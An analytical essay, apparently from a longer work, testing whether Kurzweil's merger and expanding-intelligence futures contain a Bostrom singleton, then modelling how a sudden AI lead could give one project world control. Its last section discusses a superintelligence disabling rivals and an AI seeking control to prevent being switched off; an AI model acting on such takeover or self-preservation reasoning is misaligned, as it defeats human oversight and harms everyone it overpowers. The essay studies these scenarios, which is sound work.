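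Dictators would also be unusually bad people to keep in power for ever. MacAskill thinks that people who seek such power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. Dictators would never have to hear an opposing argument, and they would have nobody with different moral views to compromise with.

Bostrom's answer is that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. If one region tried a ruinous economic system, people could leave for another, and the region could copy its neighbours. This would work well against honest mistakes. It would help much less if the government at the top turned bad, because that government could abolish the variety. Diversity could make such a turn less likely, for example by giving citizens other ways of life to compare with their own.

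A multipolar world could also get stuck in a bad state. Individual countries could use the constitutional AGI that Finnveden and colleagues describe to lock in their own regimes. If defence became much easier than attack, nobody could invade them, however badly they treated their people. MacAskill thinks the same could happen in space if each star system went to whoever reached it first. The groups that happened to be most powerful when settlement began might then keep almost all resources indefinitely.

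In such a world, the protections that Bostrom lists would largely fail. Bad states might fall behind economically, but that wouldn't topple them. Ideas could still spread across borders, which is why MacAskill doesn't count this as complete lock-in, but a regime that designed its citizens to be loyal would have little to fear from ideas. Because the bad states would not rule everyone, a uniformly terrible future is a greater risk under a singleton, but a multipolar world may be more likely to contain some terrible places that nobody can ever reform.

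A temporary singleton might avoid some of both dangers. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep humanity's options open, and Goertzel's Nanny has a time limit. But if short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones, a promise to resign isn't enough. A supreme agency by definition has no one above it to enforce that promise, so its founders would have to design it to still want to step down when the time came.

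## Applying the tests to Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines

The argument that Kurzweil's singularity contains a singleton rests mainly on his prediction that people will merge with their machines by 2045. He writes at length about how powerful the merged beings will be, but says little about who could overrule whom.

### The path to 2045

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of information technology to design the next, so each advance makes the next one easier and the technology improves exponentially. As computers become better value, people also spend more on improving them, so the growth rate itself rises. *The Six Epochs* illustrates how deceptive such growth can be with the example of a man who sees lily pads on less than 1 per cent of his lake and goes on holiday. After seven doublings, the pads have covered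 the whole lake and his fish have died.

Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his earlier book came out in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which matches the rate he gives elsewhere in the book.

Kurzweil expects an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, so that people exchanging text with it couldn't tell it from a human. He argues that the AI will by then be far better than the best humans in most fields and will have to hide this to pass, since people would recognise a program that solved any maths problem instantly as a machine. He predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of our abstract thinking, to computers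 in the cloud, which will work as extra layers of neurons. The nonbiological part of each mind will by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 our minds will have grown "many millions-fold".

The dates are tight because going from thousands to millions takes about ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at one doubling every sixteen months. People would therefore need the first thousandfold gain by about 2032, unless growth sped up or they spent much more.

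Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each building on how the last one processed information. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. The fifth is the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and he thinks an AI that passes the Turing test will bring us to it.

Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity, doubted that trends in hardware could support such forecasts. If we could model the intelligence of a small insect today, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed would only give us "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need better methods of design. He also observed that people had been just as excited about growth in population, and then in energy use, until each slowed. They then became excited about expansion into space, but dropped it in favour of computing before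 it had time to slow. Kurzweil can now reply that AI has gone from playing *Jeopardy!* to passing bar exams and writing computer code, though he partly credits new algorithms and huge amounts of data. The timetable matters little to the four tests, because a merger in 2095 would raise the same question of who was in charge.

### Passages that suggest one intelligence

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has headings such as "Runaway AI" and "Decentralization", but none contains the word "singleton". The word also doesn't appear in the first chapter of that book or in the introduction and first chapter of its successor, where he outlines the merger. Kurzweil knew some of Bostrom's work, since he cites "Existential Risks" in a note to his eighth chapter. Readers can find a singleton in these chapters only by inferring it from what he describes.

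The most suggestive passage is in Kurzweil's list of the advantages machines have over brains. He writes that two machines, or a million, can "join together to become one and then become separate again", and can do both at the same time. He adds that humans call this falling in love, but that our biological ability to do it is fleeting and unreliable.

If all the powerful machines in the world joined in this way and stayed joined, they might well be a single agent. But Kurzweil's list of what machines can pool is resources, intelligence and memories, and doesn't include goals. Two machines have no property to fight over while they share their resources, but they have to divide those resources once they separate. He also doesn't claim that every machine would join, and one group of a million joined machines could still face another group of a million.

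In the imaginary conversation that closes the chapter, Molly, a woman from 2004, asks George, a machine from 2048, whether he has access to machine knowledge as well as human knowledge. He replies, "We like to think of it as one civilization." This is weak evidence of a singleton. George is talking about knowledge, and in *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil writes that ours is already a human-machine civilization. Today's world has nearly two hundred governments, so the phrase can't imply a single ruler.

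When Molly asks whether real animals and plants will survive, George gives a more telling answer. He assures her that keeping all of them has been "the consensus for at least several years now". This suggests the machines have reached a common decision about a major feature of the domain.

Kurzweil's clearest claim of dominance is that the nonbiological part of our intelligence will eventually predominate. Biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, whereas he expects the machine intelligence in our brains to at least double in power every year. If it started at a thousandth of the biological part, it would equal it after ten years and be a thousand times greater after twenty. By the end of the century, he expects it to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. This claim is about which kind of thinking will be most common and most powerful, but a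 civilization could be almost entirely nonbiological and still consist of billions of separate people.

### Passages that suggest many

Kurzweil usually describes the merger as something that happens to individual people. In a Science Friday interview about the 2024 book, he said that thinking with a link to the cloud would "feel the same", except that people could think much deeper thoughts. He compares it to using a phone without having to type. A Cato Institute book review also interprets the merger as people augmenting themselves. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, includes personality quirks, along with knowledge and skills, in the brain power that we will combine. The mention of quirks suggests that he doesn't expect everyone to become one mind.

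His illustrations also contain many minds. To show how fast progress could become, he imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than scientists today and thinking 1,000 times faster. Molly also appears briefly in the dialogue as she will be in 2104, nearly sixty years after the singularity, and she is still herself. Her appearance is weak evidence, though, because a dialogue needs several characters whatever its author believes about the future.

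Some people may not merge with machines. Kurzweil expects the superhuman intelligences to look after those who remain biological, using only a trivial part of their power, and to seem like devoted servants to them. In his dialogue, Molly fears becoming a pet and worries that the machines will want the matter and energy she wastes by having a body. Kurzweil, as "Ray", answers that the amount she uses is insignificant and that preserving the biological heritage will be well worth it.

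Kurzweil (2024) writes most plainly about power in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a *TIME* essay adapted from the new book. He wants us to aim for a world where AI's powers are "broadly distributed", because he thinks its effects would then match what people in general care about. He also praises a principle from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, that superintelligence should benefit everyone rather than one state or organization. These are hopes rather than predictions, and urging people to aim for a wide distribution implies that it might not happen by itself.

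One reason Kurzweil gives for expecting things to go well is that companies have to sell each step towards superintelligence to people who want it to solve real problems. He argues that it will therefore grow out of the whole economy and reflect our values, because in an important sense it "will *be* us". He had used almost the same words in 2005. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard asks "But which of us?" and answers that it will be the wealthy and powerful at first.

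Hibbard's question exposes a gap in the argument, because an AI that reflects its customers' values reflects the values of people who can pay, and they may disagree with one another. If "us" means all of humanity, AI will reflect our conflicts too. If "us" means a small group that merged first, the merger could give that group enormous power over everyone else.

### Agency

We can test whether the world of 2048 has a decision-maker by asking what would happen if some machines rejected the consensus about plants and animals and started turning a rainforest into computers. Kurzweil doesn't say whether anyone would stop them or merely disapprove.

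Ray's reassurance to Molly doesn't help, because he gives reasons the machines would choose to spare her. He explains that the biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would give up very little by preserving it. This argument could persuade each machine separately, without any of them answering to a common authority. It also wouldn't stop a machine that wanted the forest for some other reason.

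Joined machines would be one agency for as long as they acted on a single plan. To remain one agency, they would need a rule that still bound any machine that separated. Without such a rule, a machine could leave with its share of the resources and do as it liked, so the union would depend on its members choosing to stay.

The verdict on agency is therefore "not shown". The merger could have a single decision-maker, and George's consensus is some evidence of one, but Kurzweil describes no procedure that settles disputes for the whole civilization.

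### Control

The merged civilization would have the physical means to determine the major features of its domain. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to let us rearrange matter molecule by molecule, and microscopic robots to clean up pollution. But a civilization can have such means without anyone in it controlling all of them. Today, for example, the world's armies together could occupy any country, though nobody commands them all.

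In the *TIME* essay, Kurzweil describes a world in which nobody has this kind of control. He thinks it is very difficult to usefully restrict the development of any fundamental AI capability. He expects military powers to have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, because it could be decisive in war and bring huge economic benefits, and he warns that they may neglect safety while racing. Any singleton could stop such a race.

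Kurzweil's remedy is to improve existing institutions. He finds it encouraging that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on safe AI in 2023 and that the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and he thinks much will depend on how quickly policymakers learn from their mistakes. These measures rely on many separate governments, so the world fails the test of control on the way to the merger. Whether it would pass afterward is unclear, because Kurzweil doesn't explain who would levy taxes or allocate territory.

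### Uniqueness

Kurzweil assumes that rival states will exist while people develop the technology for the merger. In the essay he asks readers to imagine an enemy sending AI-controlled war machines against them, and asks whether they would want even more intelligent machines to defeat them. He thinks this is the main reason the campaign to ban killer robots has made so little progress. China was the only major military power to endorse the campaign, and it later clarified that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development.

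Merging with AI wouldn't end these rivalries. If the generals of two hostile states connected their brains to the cloud, they would become much better at planning to defeat each other. They might also find it easier to reach an agreement, but the states would still be two powers unless one gave up its independence.

Opposition could also come from within each country. Hibbard notes that Kurzweil quotes Leon Furth, Vice President Gore's national security adviser, who warned that most Americans would not "sit still" while an elite uploaded itself into a cyberspace paradise. An elite that had only begun to merge with machines would still depend on power stations, factories and data centres that other people could shut down.

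In his 1998 comment, the philosopher Max More gave a reason to expect several powers. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of humans and machines, in which case it could spread quickly. A technology that people add to their own brains has millions of potential buyers, and sellers gain by reaching as many as they can. A government could still keep the best version for itself, as governments do with some weapons.

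The world Kurzweil describes before the merger fails the test of uniqueness because it has more than one independent power. To pass by 2045, it would have to lose all but one of them, and he mentions no event that would cause this.

### Persistence

Nonbiological intelligence would probably stay dominant, because once it was a million times greater than biological intelligence and still growing, brains without machines could hardly catch up. But persistence in Bostrom's sense requires a particular agency that can hold off its challengers, including nonbiological ones.

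Kurzweil's dialogue hints at the means a singleton would need. Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of the English machine-breakers, recalls hiding from the authorities for a few years in the early 1800s and suspects that hiding from the machines will be harder. Molly agrees that it will be difficult to hide from the microscopic robots Kurzweil calls nanobots, while Ray expects the new intelligence to have great respect for its biological heritage. George has already told Molly that the machines will find any documents she tries to erase. Whoever controlled surveillance this good could detect most conspiracies. Kurzweil doesn't say who would control it, and if several powers had nanobots, they could all spy on one another.

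Very fast progress would make any ruler's position harder to defend. Kurzweil's 1,000 accelerated scientists would experience one calendar year as about a millennium. Suppose a government has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling to some new invention in each year of research at today's pace. If scientists fitted a thousand years of research into one, the government's chance of surviving that year would be about 37 per cent. This understates the chances of a ruler who also thinks a thousand times faster and can respond in time. But such a ruler would have to keep up with every laboratory in the world, because a challenger would need only one invention that the ruler had missed.

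The verdict is that a kind of intelligence persists, but Kurzweil gives no reason to think that any one agency does.

### What would turn the merger into a singleton

"Dominant" can describe either a type of thing or a single ruler. Cars have dominated the roads since they replaced horses, but no one driver rules the rest. In the 1998 discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen made the related point that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. He added that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to rule every part of other people's lives, and noted that Feynman never ran for President. Kurzweil's nonbiological intelligence dominates as a type, as cars do, so the merger needs an extra premise to produce a singleton.

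One such premise is a shared decision procedure. The machines' consensus would provide one if it came from a vote or a court whose rulings nobody could defy. The link to the cloud could also provide one, less attractively. Kurzweil expects our thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, and he asks where human decision-making will be then. If the nonbiological part of each mind had a thousand times the capacity of the biological part, 99.9 per cent of everyone's capacity to think would be in machines. If one company ran all those machines and could alter them as it pleased, it might be able to change what its customers wanted, including any wish to leave. It would then be the decision-maker, even if billions of people still felt like individuals.

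A common supplier wouldn't be enough to create a singleton. Thousands of competing businesses already rent computers from the same firm without taking orders from it. The supplier would need the power to rewrite people's thoughts, and governments and rival suppliers would have to be unable to stop it from doing so. Secure encryption, several independent clouds or the option of running one's extra neurons on a computer at home would all make such control harder.

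The other premise is a lasting lead for one party. If everyone's computing power doubles every *d* months, a party that starts *t* months early will always have

2^(*t*/*d*)

times as much as one that starts later with the same resources. With a doubling time of sixteen months, a one-year lead is worth a factor of about 1.7, and a four-year lead a factor of 8. These are useful advantages, but they don't grow, and larger spending by the latecomer could cancel them.

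The advantage grows greatly if the doubling time shrinks, as Kurzweil expects. At one doubling a month, a one-year lead would be worth a factor of 4,096. The near-vertical growth he predicts could thus turn a modest head start into an overwhelming one. This is the strongest support in his texts for the idea that one party will end up in charge, although he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. The argument also depends on rivals being unable to copy the leader's methods or buy its machines. He expects information technology to keep getting cheaper, which would help latecomers as long as the leader let them buy it.

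### Vinge, Brin and Chislenko on one mind or many

Vinge had raised the possibility of a collective awakening in a 1993 essay. If people put networked computers into enough of the objects around them, he wrote, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Waking together would not make them one mind, just as the people of a town do not become one mind when all their alarm clocks ring at seven. Vinge also wondered what would happen when pieces of an ego could be copied and merged, and when a self-awareness could grow or shrink. There might then be no definite number of minds at a given moment, but one could still ask whether anyone was able to defy a decision.

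The novelist David Brin addressed the choice in his comment on Vinge. He recalled the idea of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, that we will all combine into a single, almost godlike "macro-entity". He noted that the physicist Frank Tipler and the novelist Isaac Asimov had offered similar visions. Brin had never found this appealing, at least in the standard version, where the being absorbs everyone and then thinks "just one thought at a time". That being would easily pass the test of agency, and would be a singleton if it could also steer its domain and hold off anyone it had not absorbed.

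Brin preferred the version in his own novel *Earth*, in which people remain individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. Kurzweil's merger is much closer to this than to Teilhard's macro-entity. The arrangement in *Earth* would be a singleton if the planetary layer could overrule the individuals, but not if it was just something they shared.

Brin also mentioned a sequel he was writing to Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which conservative robots might work for thousands of years to prevent a human singularity because they fear it would harm us. If nobody could resist them, these robots could form a singleton without a singularity.

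Chislenko hoped for many minds in a "free-market Society of Mind", a phrase that borrows from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's theory that each mind consists of many simple agents. Chislenko's society would have diverse goals, coordinated without coercion, and sophisticated safeguards to keep it in balance. He feared the alternative, a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", named after the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. To avoid it, he wanted more research on contracts, game theory and systems of many agents. His own project, the Hypereconomy, was a model in which independent agents would trade information about what they valued, while "meta-agents" coordinated them and decided who owned which knowledge.

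A difficulty arises when an agent ignores a meta-agent's ruling and takes what it wants. If the safeguards could stop any agent from doing this, however strong, the system running them would be the highest authority, and Chislenko's free market would exist inside a singleton. That singleton would be close to what McCluskey called a noncoercive world government, although it would have to coerce anyone who tried to coerce others. If the safeguards couldn't stop the strongest agents, there would be no singleton, but the market would stay free only as long as those agents preferred trading to taking what they wanted by force.

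## Applying the tests to Kurzweil's intelligent universe

Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is the fifth of his six epochs. In the sixth, when "the universe wakes up", intelligence from Earth turns the matter around it into computers and then spreads through the rest of the universe. This future looks more like a singleton than the merger does, because one civilization ends up occupying all of space.

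### From the solar system to the universe

Kurzweil uses "saturating" matter and energy to mean using them for computation as well as the laws of physics allow. He expects us to come close to this limit in our own neighbourhood and then spread outward, quickly reaching the maximum speed at which information can travel. In an interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) says the expanding intelligence would "convert and absorb into itself" all the matter and energy it met.

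In his talk *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) predicts that we will completely saturate the Earth and the solar system some time in the twenty-second century. In *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, Kurzweil (2008) writes that it will take us only a quarter of a millennium to go from sending messages on horseback to saturating the solar system. He calculates that by 2100 our civilization will perform about 10^69 calculations per second, compared with 10^26 for all human brains.

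Kurzweil accepts that intelligence will spread slowly through the rest of the universe if nothing can travel faster than light and space has no shortcuts. But he suggests that extremely intelligent beings may find shortcuts such as wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space, and he thinks we would then saturate the whole universe within 300 years. He stresses in the talk that this is a conjecture, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he calls getting round the speed of light "highly speculative". Either way, he expects the whole universe to become intelligent eventually.

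The figure of 300 years comes from extending a trend. Kurzweil assumes that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, so in thirty decades it would grow by a factor of 10^90. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the universe can hold about 10^90 bits. But this calculation only shows when the trend would reach that limit, not that anyone could reach all the matter in the universe by then. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so getting there within 300 years would require travelling at more than 8,000 times the speed of light.

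### Limits to growth

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, compares exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps doubling only until it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. He thinks every exponential process in the real world ends similarly. Kurzweil agrees that there is a limit but disagrees about how far away it is. He expects his law of accelerating returns to hold until we have nearly saturated the matter around us.

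Expansion into space would not restore the old rate of growth. A footnote in *The Future of Human Evolution* points out that even a civilization colonizing in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while its population could grow exponentially. Another year of expansion would add about 3 per cent to the volume of a territory with a radius of 100 light years, and about 0.3 per cent at 1,000 light years. Beings used to doubling their computing power every year would have to share a nearly fixed stock of matter or fight over it, so the sixth epoch would have the kind of coordination problem that a singleton could solve.

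The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, prefers to explain cosmic history through energy rather than information. He measures a system's complexity by how much energy flows through each gram of it every second. Stars and galaxies generally score between 0.001 and 100 ergs, plants and animals between 1,000 and 100,000, and human societies and their machines higher still. He draws cosmic history as an arrow with no particular destination. He calls each big step up the scale a singularity, meaning a major evolutionary milestone, and sees no reason to think that the next one will matter more than the others.

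If Chaisson is right, the trend towards complexity gives us reason to expect more complex things, but not to expect that they will fill the universe. Bess objects similarly that Kurzweil treats the cosmos like an acorn growing into an oak, when history probably has no predetermined end. Kurzweil does call saturation "the destiny of the universe", but he also has an argument that can be plausible without a cosmic plan. He argues that intelligent beings always want wider horizons and will have the technology to reach them.

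Chaisson's measure also suggests a practical difficulty, though he doesn't apply it to the sixth epoch. The top of his range for animals, 100,000 ergs per second per gram, is 10 watts per kilogram. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, so at that rate it could power about 4 × 10^25 kilograms of thinking matter. That is less than the mass of seven Earths, and Jupiter alone has the mass of more than 300. Most of the solar system's matter would therefore have to sit idle or run on much less energy per kilogram than an animal does. Kurzweil could reply that his definition requires only the best possible use of matter, and that better computers need less energy for each calculation. This seems right, but someone would still have to decide how to allocate the sunlight.

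### Why Kurzweil thinks we are alone

Kurzweil argues that no other civilizations exist, and if he is right, none would resist the expansion he predicts. Many astronomers have thought otherwise because of the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy we might hear from. It multiplies the number of stars in the galaxy by the fraction with planets, the fraction of those planets with life, and so on. Carl Sagan estimated around a million such civilizations, and Frank Drake around 10,000.

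If there were that many civilizations, Kurzweil reasons, they would have started at very different times, and most of those more advanced than us would be millions or billions of years ahead. But a civilization needs only a few centuries to get from crude mechanical technology to transforming its whole region of space. If other civilizations had reached our level at random times over the past five billion years, only about one in 17 million would have done so within the last 300 years, and the rest would have had time to rebuild their surroundings.

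We should therefore see their work all over the sky, and we don't. Kurzweil accepts that any one civilization might have destroyed itself or decided to keep quiet, but finds it incredible that all of them did. In *The Singularity* (2001), he had claimed only that there was no indication of such intelligence anywhere else. By the 2002 talk he considered other civilizations very unlikely, and in 2008 he concluded that "they don't exist".

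It may seem a strange coincidence that we are first, but Kurzweil says in the talk that if we weren't in the lead, "we wouldn't be having this conversation". At most, this explains why we would be first in our own region. If old civilizations fill their regions and leave no room for new ones, a young civilization can only appear in an unfilled region, where it will find nobody ahead of it nearby even if there are hundreds of older civilizations further away.

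This is as close as Kurzweil comes to claiming uniqueness. If he is right, no alien power could thwart a ruler of the Earth, which is one of the requirements of Bostrom's definition. But his argument is about the number of civilizations, and a single civilization can contain many independent powers. The people of Easter Island, for example, were about as isolated as any society has been, and they still had rival clans.

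### How empty is the sky?

Later work supports part of Kurzweil's conclusion with a different argument. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, finds a substantial probability that we are alone in the galaxy. As the historian Richard Carrier explains, the paper calculates this probability using the Drake equation, taking into account how uncertain we are about each quantity in it.

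Suppose, for example, there is a 50 per cent chance that life starts easily and the galaxy has a million other civilizations, and a 50 per cent chance that life is so rare that there are no others. The average is 500,000 civilizations, which makes the silence look very puzzling, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone. On this view a quiet sky needs no special explanation, whether or not Kurzweil is right that civilizations transform their surroundings within a few centuries.

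*Answering Fermi's Paradox* explains the silence differently. It argues that a biological species that invents radio astronomy will build "artilects", machines far more intelligent than itself, within a few centuries. Artilects would have little reason to send radio signals to creatures as primitive as us. Kurzweil has a good reply, because his argument doesn't depend on anyone trying to contact us. He expects an advanced civilization's computing and communication to produce vast electromagnetic traces, even if it has found a better way than radio to send messages.

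But he also says in the talk that a civilization intelligent enough to saturate its surroundings could hide from us if it wanted to. His case then depends on how unlikely it is that all of them would want to, and so on how many there are. If each has a 90 per cent chance of hiding or dying out, the chance that a million civilizations would all be silent is practically nil, but for ten it is about 35 per cent. The argument is therefore strong against Sagan's million but weak against a handful, and one hidden civilization would be enough to fail the test of uniqueness.

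Distance weakens the argument further, since we see remote galaxies as they were long ago. If a civilization a billion light years away starts to expand at 90 per cent of the speed of light, we see the first sign of it after a billion years, and it arrives about 111 million years later. At 99 per cent, we would have only about 10 million years' warning. Both figures ignore the expansion of space. Kurzweil thinks our own expansion will quickly approach the maximum speed, and if other civilizations do the same, we would see them only shortly before they arrived.

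Hanson and his co-authors modelled this possibility in 2021. In their model, civilizations expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop new ones from arising there. Others may then already hold much of the universe although we see none of them, and the empty sky is evidence that they expand very quickly. Kurzweil considers the reply that other civilizations are too far away for their light to have reached us, and answers that the search for signals will then fail anyway. This is true, but such a civilization could still become a rival later.

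If wormholes worked as Kurzweil hopes, the silence would be much better evidence that we are alone, because an older civilization anywhere in the universe could have reached us by now. If nothing can travel faster than light, the silence is mainly evidence about our own part of the universe. A world government could then be safe from aliens for many millions of years, which is long enough for most purposes, but Kurzweil couldn't conclude that the whole universe is free for us to fill.

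### Who decides to expand?

Kurzweil often writes as if the sixth epoch had a decision-maker. In the 2003 interview he complains that cosmologists never give intelligence a role in the fate of the universe. Physical forces might be about to make the universe fly apart, he says, but the civilization that fills it will decide to do something different. An agency that could do this would have more control than any ruler Bostrom describes. But Kurzweil uses "civilization" the way people use "humanity" when they say "humanity decided to go to the Moon". The US government made that decision, and most of humanity had no say in it.

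In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil asks whether the intelligent universe will be many beings or one, or whether we will all have merged. He says we can speculate about this, and adds only that we will be very intelligent and able to decide whether to continue expanding. He could hardly have left the number of beings open if he thought the sixth epoch required a single agency.

The decision whether to continue expanding is a useful test case. Suppose that most of the solar system's inhabitants want to leave the other stars alone, but a few want to settle them. If nobody can stop the few, the expansion will happen whatever the majority wants. Preventing it would take an agency that could restrain everyone. Without a singleton, then, we should expect intelligence to spread as far and as fast as it can, as in Hanson's model of the race to colonize space. An expansion that stopped at an agreed boundary,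 which no one ever crossed, would be much better evidence of a singleton than one that never stopped.

The speed Kurzweil expects would also make the expansion very hard to control once it had begun. If a fleet left at 99 per cent of the speed of light and the people at home changed their minds a year later, their message would need 99 years to catch up. If the fleet travelled at the speed of light, the message would never reach it.

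Bostrom's singleton could delay launching colonists until it was sure they would stay loyal. In Kurzweil's account, the expansion starts when we approach the limits of nearby matter, and nobody first has to settle what the colonists will owe to those who stay behind or check that they will keep their promises.

The colonists would share an origin and much knowledge, but this wouldn't keep them united for long. Suppose a young colony at the nearest star increased its computing power a thousandfold every decade, the rate Kurzweil assumes in his talk. It would become more than 300 times as powerful in the eight and a half years or so it took to ask Earth a question and get an answer. The colony might not think the answer worth waiting for, even if it had fully respected Earth's judgment when it left.

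Wormholes could solve this problem by letting the centre quickly consult its colonies and send them help. They would make a singleton the size of the universe much more feasible, but a rebel colony could also use them to attack the centre without warning. Kurzweil doesn't discuss who would control the wormholes.

The table compares Bostrom's singleton with the two stages of Kurzweil's future.

| Test | Bostrom's singleton | Kurzweil's merger | Kurzweil's intelligent universe |
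|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | One agency makes the decisions at the highest level | Not shown: the machines reach a consensus, but Kurzweil describes no way of settling disputes | Left open: he asks whether there will be one being or many |
| Control | The agency can determine the major features of its domain | Absent on the way to the merger and unclear afterwards | The civilization could reshape matter everywhere, but he names nobody who could stop the expansion |
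| Uniqueness | No independent power within reach can threaten or thwart the agency | Rival states exist beforehand, and he mentions no event that would unite them | He argues that there are no other civilizations, but our own could still contain rival powers |
| Persistence | The agency can prevent threats from inside and outside | Nonbiological intelligence stays dominant, but perhaps under changing rulers | Intelligence lasts and spreads, but nothing keeps the colonies loyal |

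## Estimating whether a sudden lead could create a singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a single project getting so far ahead in machine intelligence that it can take over the world. Kurzweil never describes an event that would leave one power in charge of everything. Bostrom's project would create a singleton only if it gained a decisive strategic advantage and then chose to use it, and both are open to doubt.

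### Takeoff speed and the size of the lead

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom starts by comparing its length with the leading project's head start. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far ahead. If takeoff is moderately fast, either outcome is possible.

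In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the book's chapter on takeoff, Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, including any effort by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance might drop sharply at around human level, because a new machine could find unused resources. For example, a machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. If it ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy enough hardware to scale it up thousands of times.

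These examples fit today's AI less well than the AI people imagined in 2014. Language models read much of the internet during training, so they gain most of the advantage of reading it before they reach human level in every field. The largest models also need huge data centres, and nobody can quickly buy a thousand times as many. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a slow takeoff remains possible, particularly if the first human-level machine needs expensive supercomputers. But a company that has finished training a model can use the same computers to run many copies of it, so some spare capacity would remain.

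He also expects optimization power to grow. A promising project attracts money and researchers. At some point it reaches what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each improvement increases the optimization power available for the next one.

A moderate takeoff could still have a single winner. Bostrom imagines two projects that each need nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. If one starts six months before the other, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. He thinks the leader could use those three months to disable its rival and establish a singleton.

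Bostrom estimates realistic leads from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The gaps between them were about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, four for satellites, one for human spaceflight, four for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. He concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. Such leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. None of the six made either country ruler of the world, even those that lasted four or five years. Whether a lead creates a singleton depends on how much power the leader gains while it is ahead.

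As with Kurzweil's early starters, how much a lead matters depends on how fast capability doubles. A four-month lead puts a project ahead by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 400 if it doubles every two weeks.

In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would shrink. Bostrom gives a simple model in which outside effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months until the crossover. The system then adds its own effort, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as powerful just under 18 months after the crossover. The table adds to his model a rival that follows the same path four months later. It gives capacity as a multiple of the leader's capacity at the crossover.

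| Time since the leader's crossover | Leader's capacity | Rival's capacity | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 | 0.86 | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 times |
| 17 months | 25 | 4.7 | 5.4 times |
| Just under 18 months | 1,000 | 6 | 170 times |

The rival is four months behind the whole time, but nearly all of the leader's advantage appears in the last month. Anyone who measured that advantage during the first year would think the race was close.

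The model must fail before 18 months, when its curve goes to infinity, because physical limits would intervene, as Bostrom notes. If both systems levelled off at 1,000, the rival would catch up about four months after the leader reached that level. The leader would have to act within that time, which might be too short if it first needed to build factories or weapons.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

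From 1945 until the Soviet Union built a bomb in 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have obtained one. It could have built as many bombs as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The United States did neither, and Bostrom asks whether the things that restrain people would also restrain a superintelligent machine.

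One of them is diminishing returns. A state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much, even though it would keep the same amount on average. Suppose the value of territory to a state rises with the square root of its area. The gamble would then be worth taking only if the chance of success was at least about 32 per cent. An AI that valued every square mile equally would accept any chance above 10 per cent.

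The United States of 1945 was rich and secure, so it had a lot to lose by gambling. But Bostrom's contrast with an AI only works if the AI has goals it can never fully satisfy. An AI with a modest goal would gain less from ruling the world, though it might still want control to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Moral rules also restrain people. Bostrom points out that humans often refuse to do certain things whatever the consequences, or act according to what they see as their role. A machine need not do either, though its makers could try to give it similar rules. They would have an obvious reason to try, since they might be among the first people it overpowered.

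People also hesitate because they can't foresee the results of an unprecedented and irreversible act, and revolutions often disappoint those who start them. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be less confused about what would follow. This is plausible for engineering questions, but perhaps less so for predicting what another superintelligence would do.

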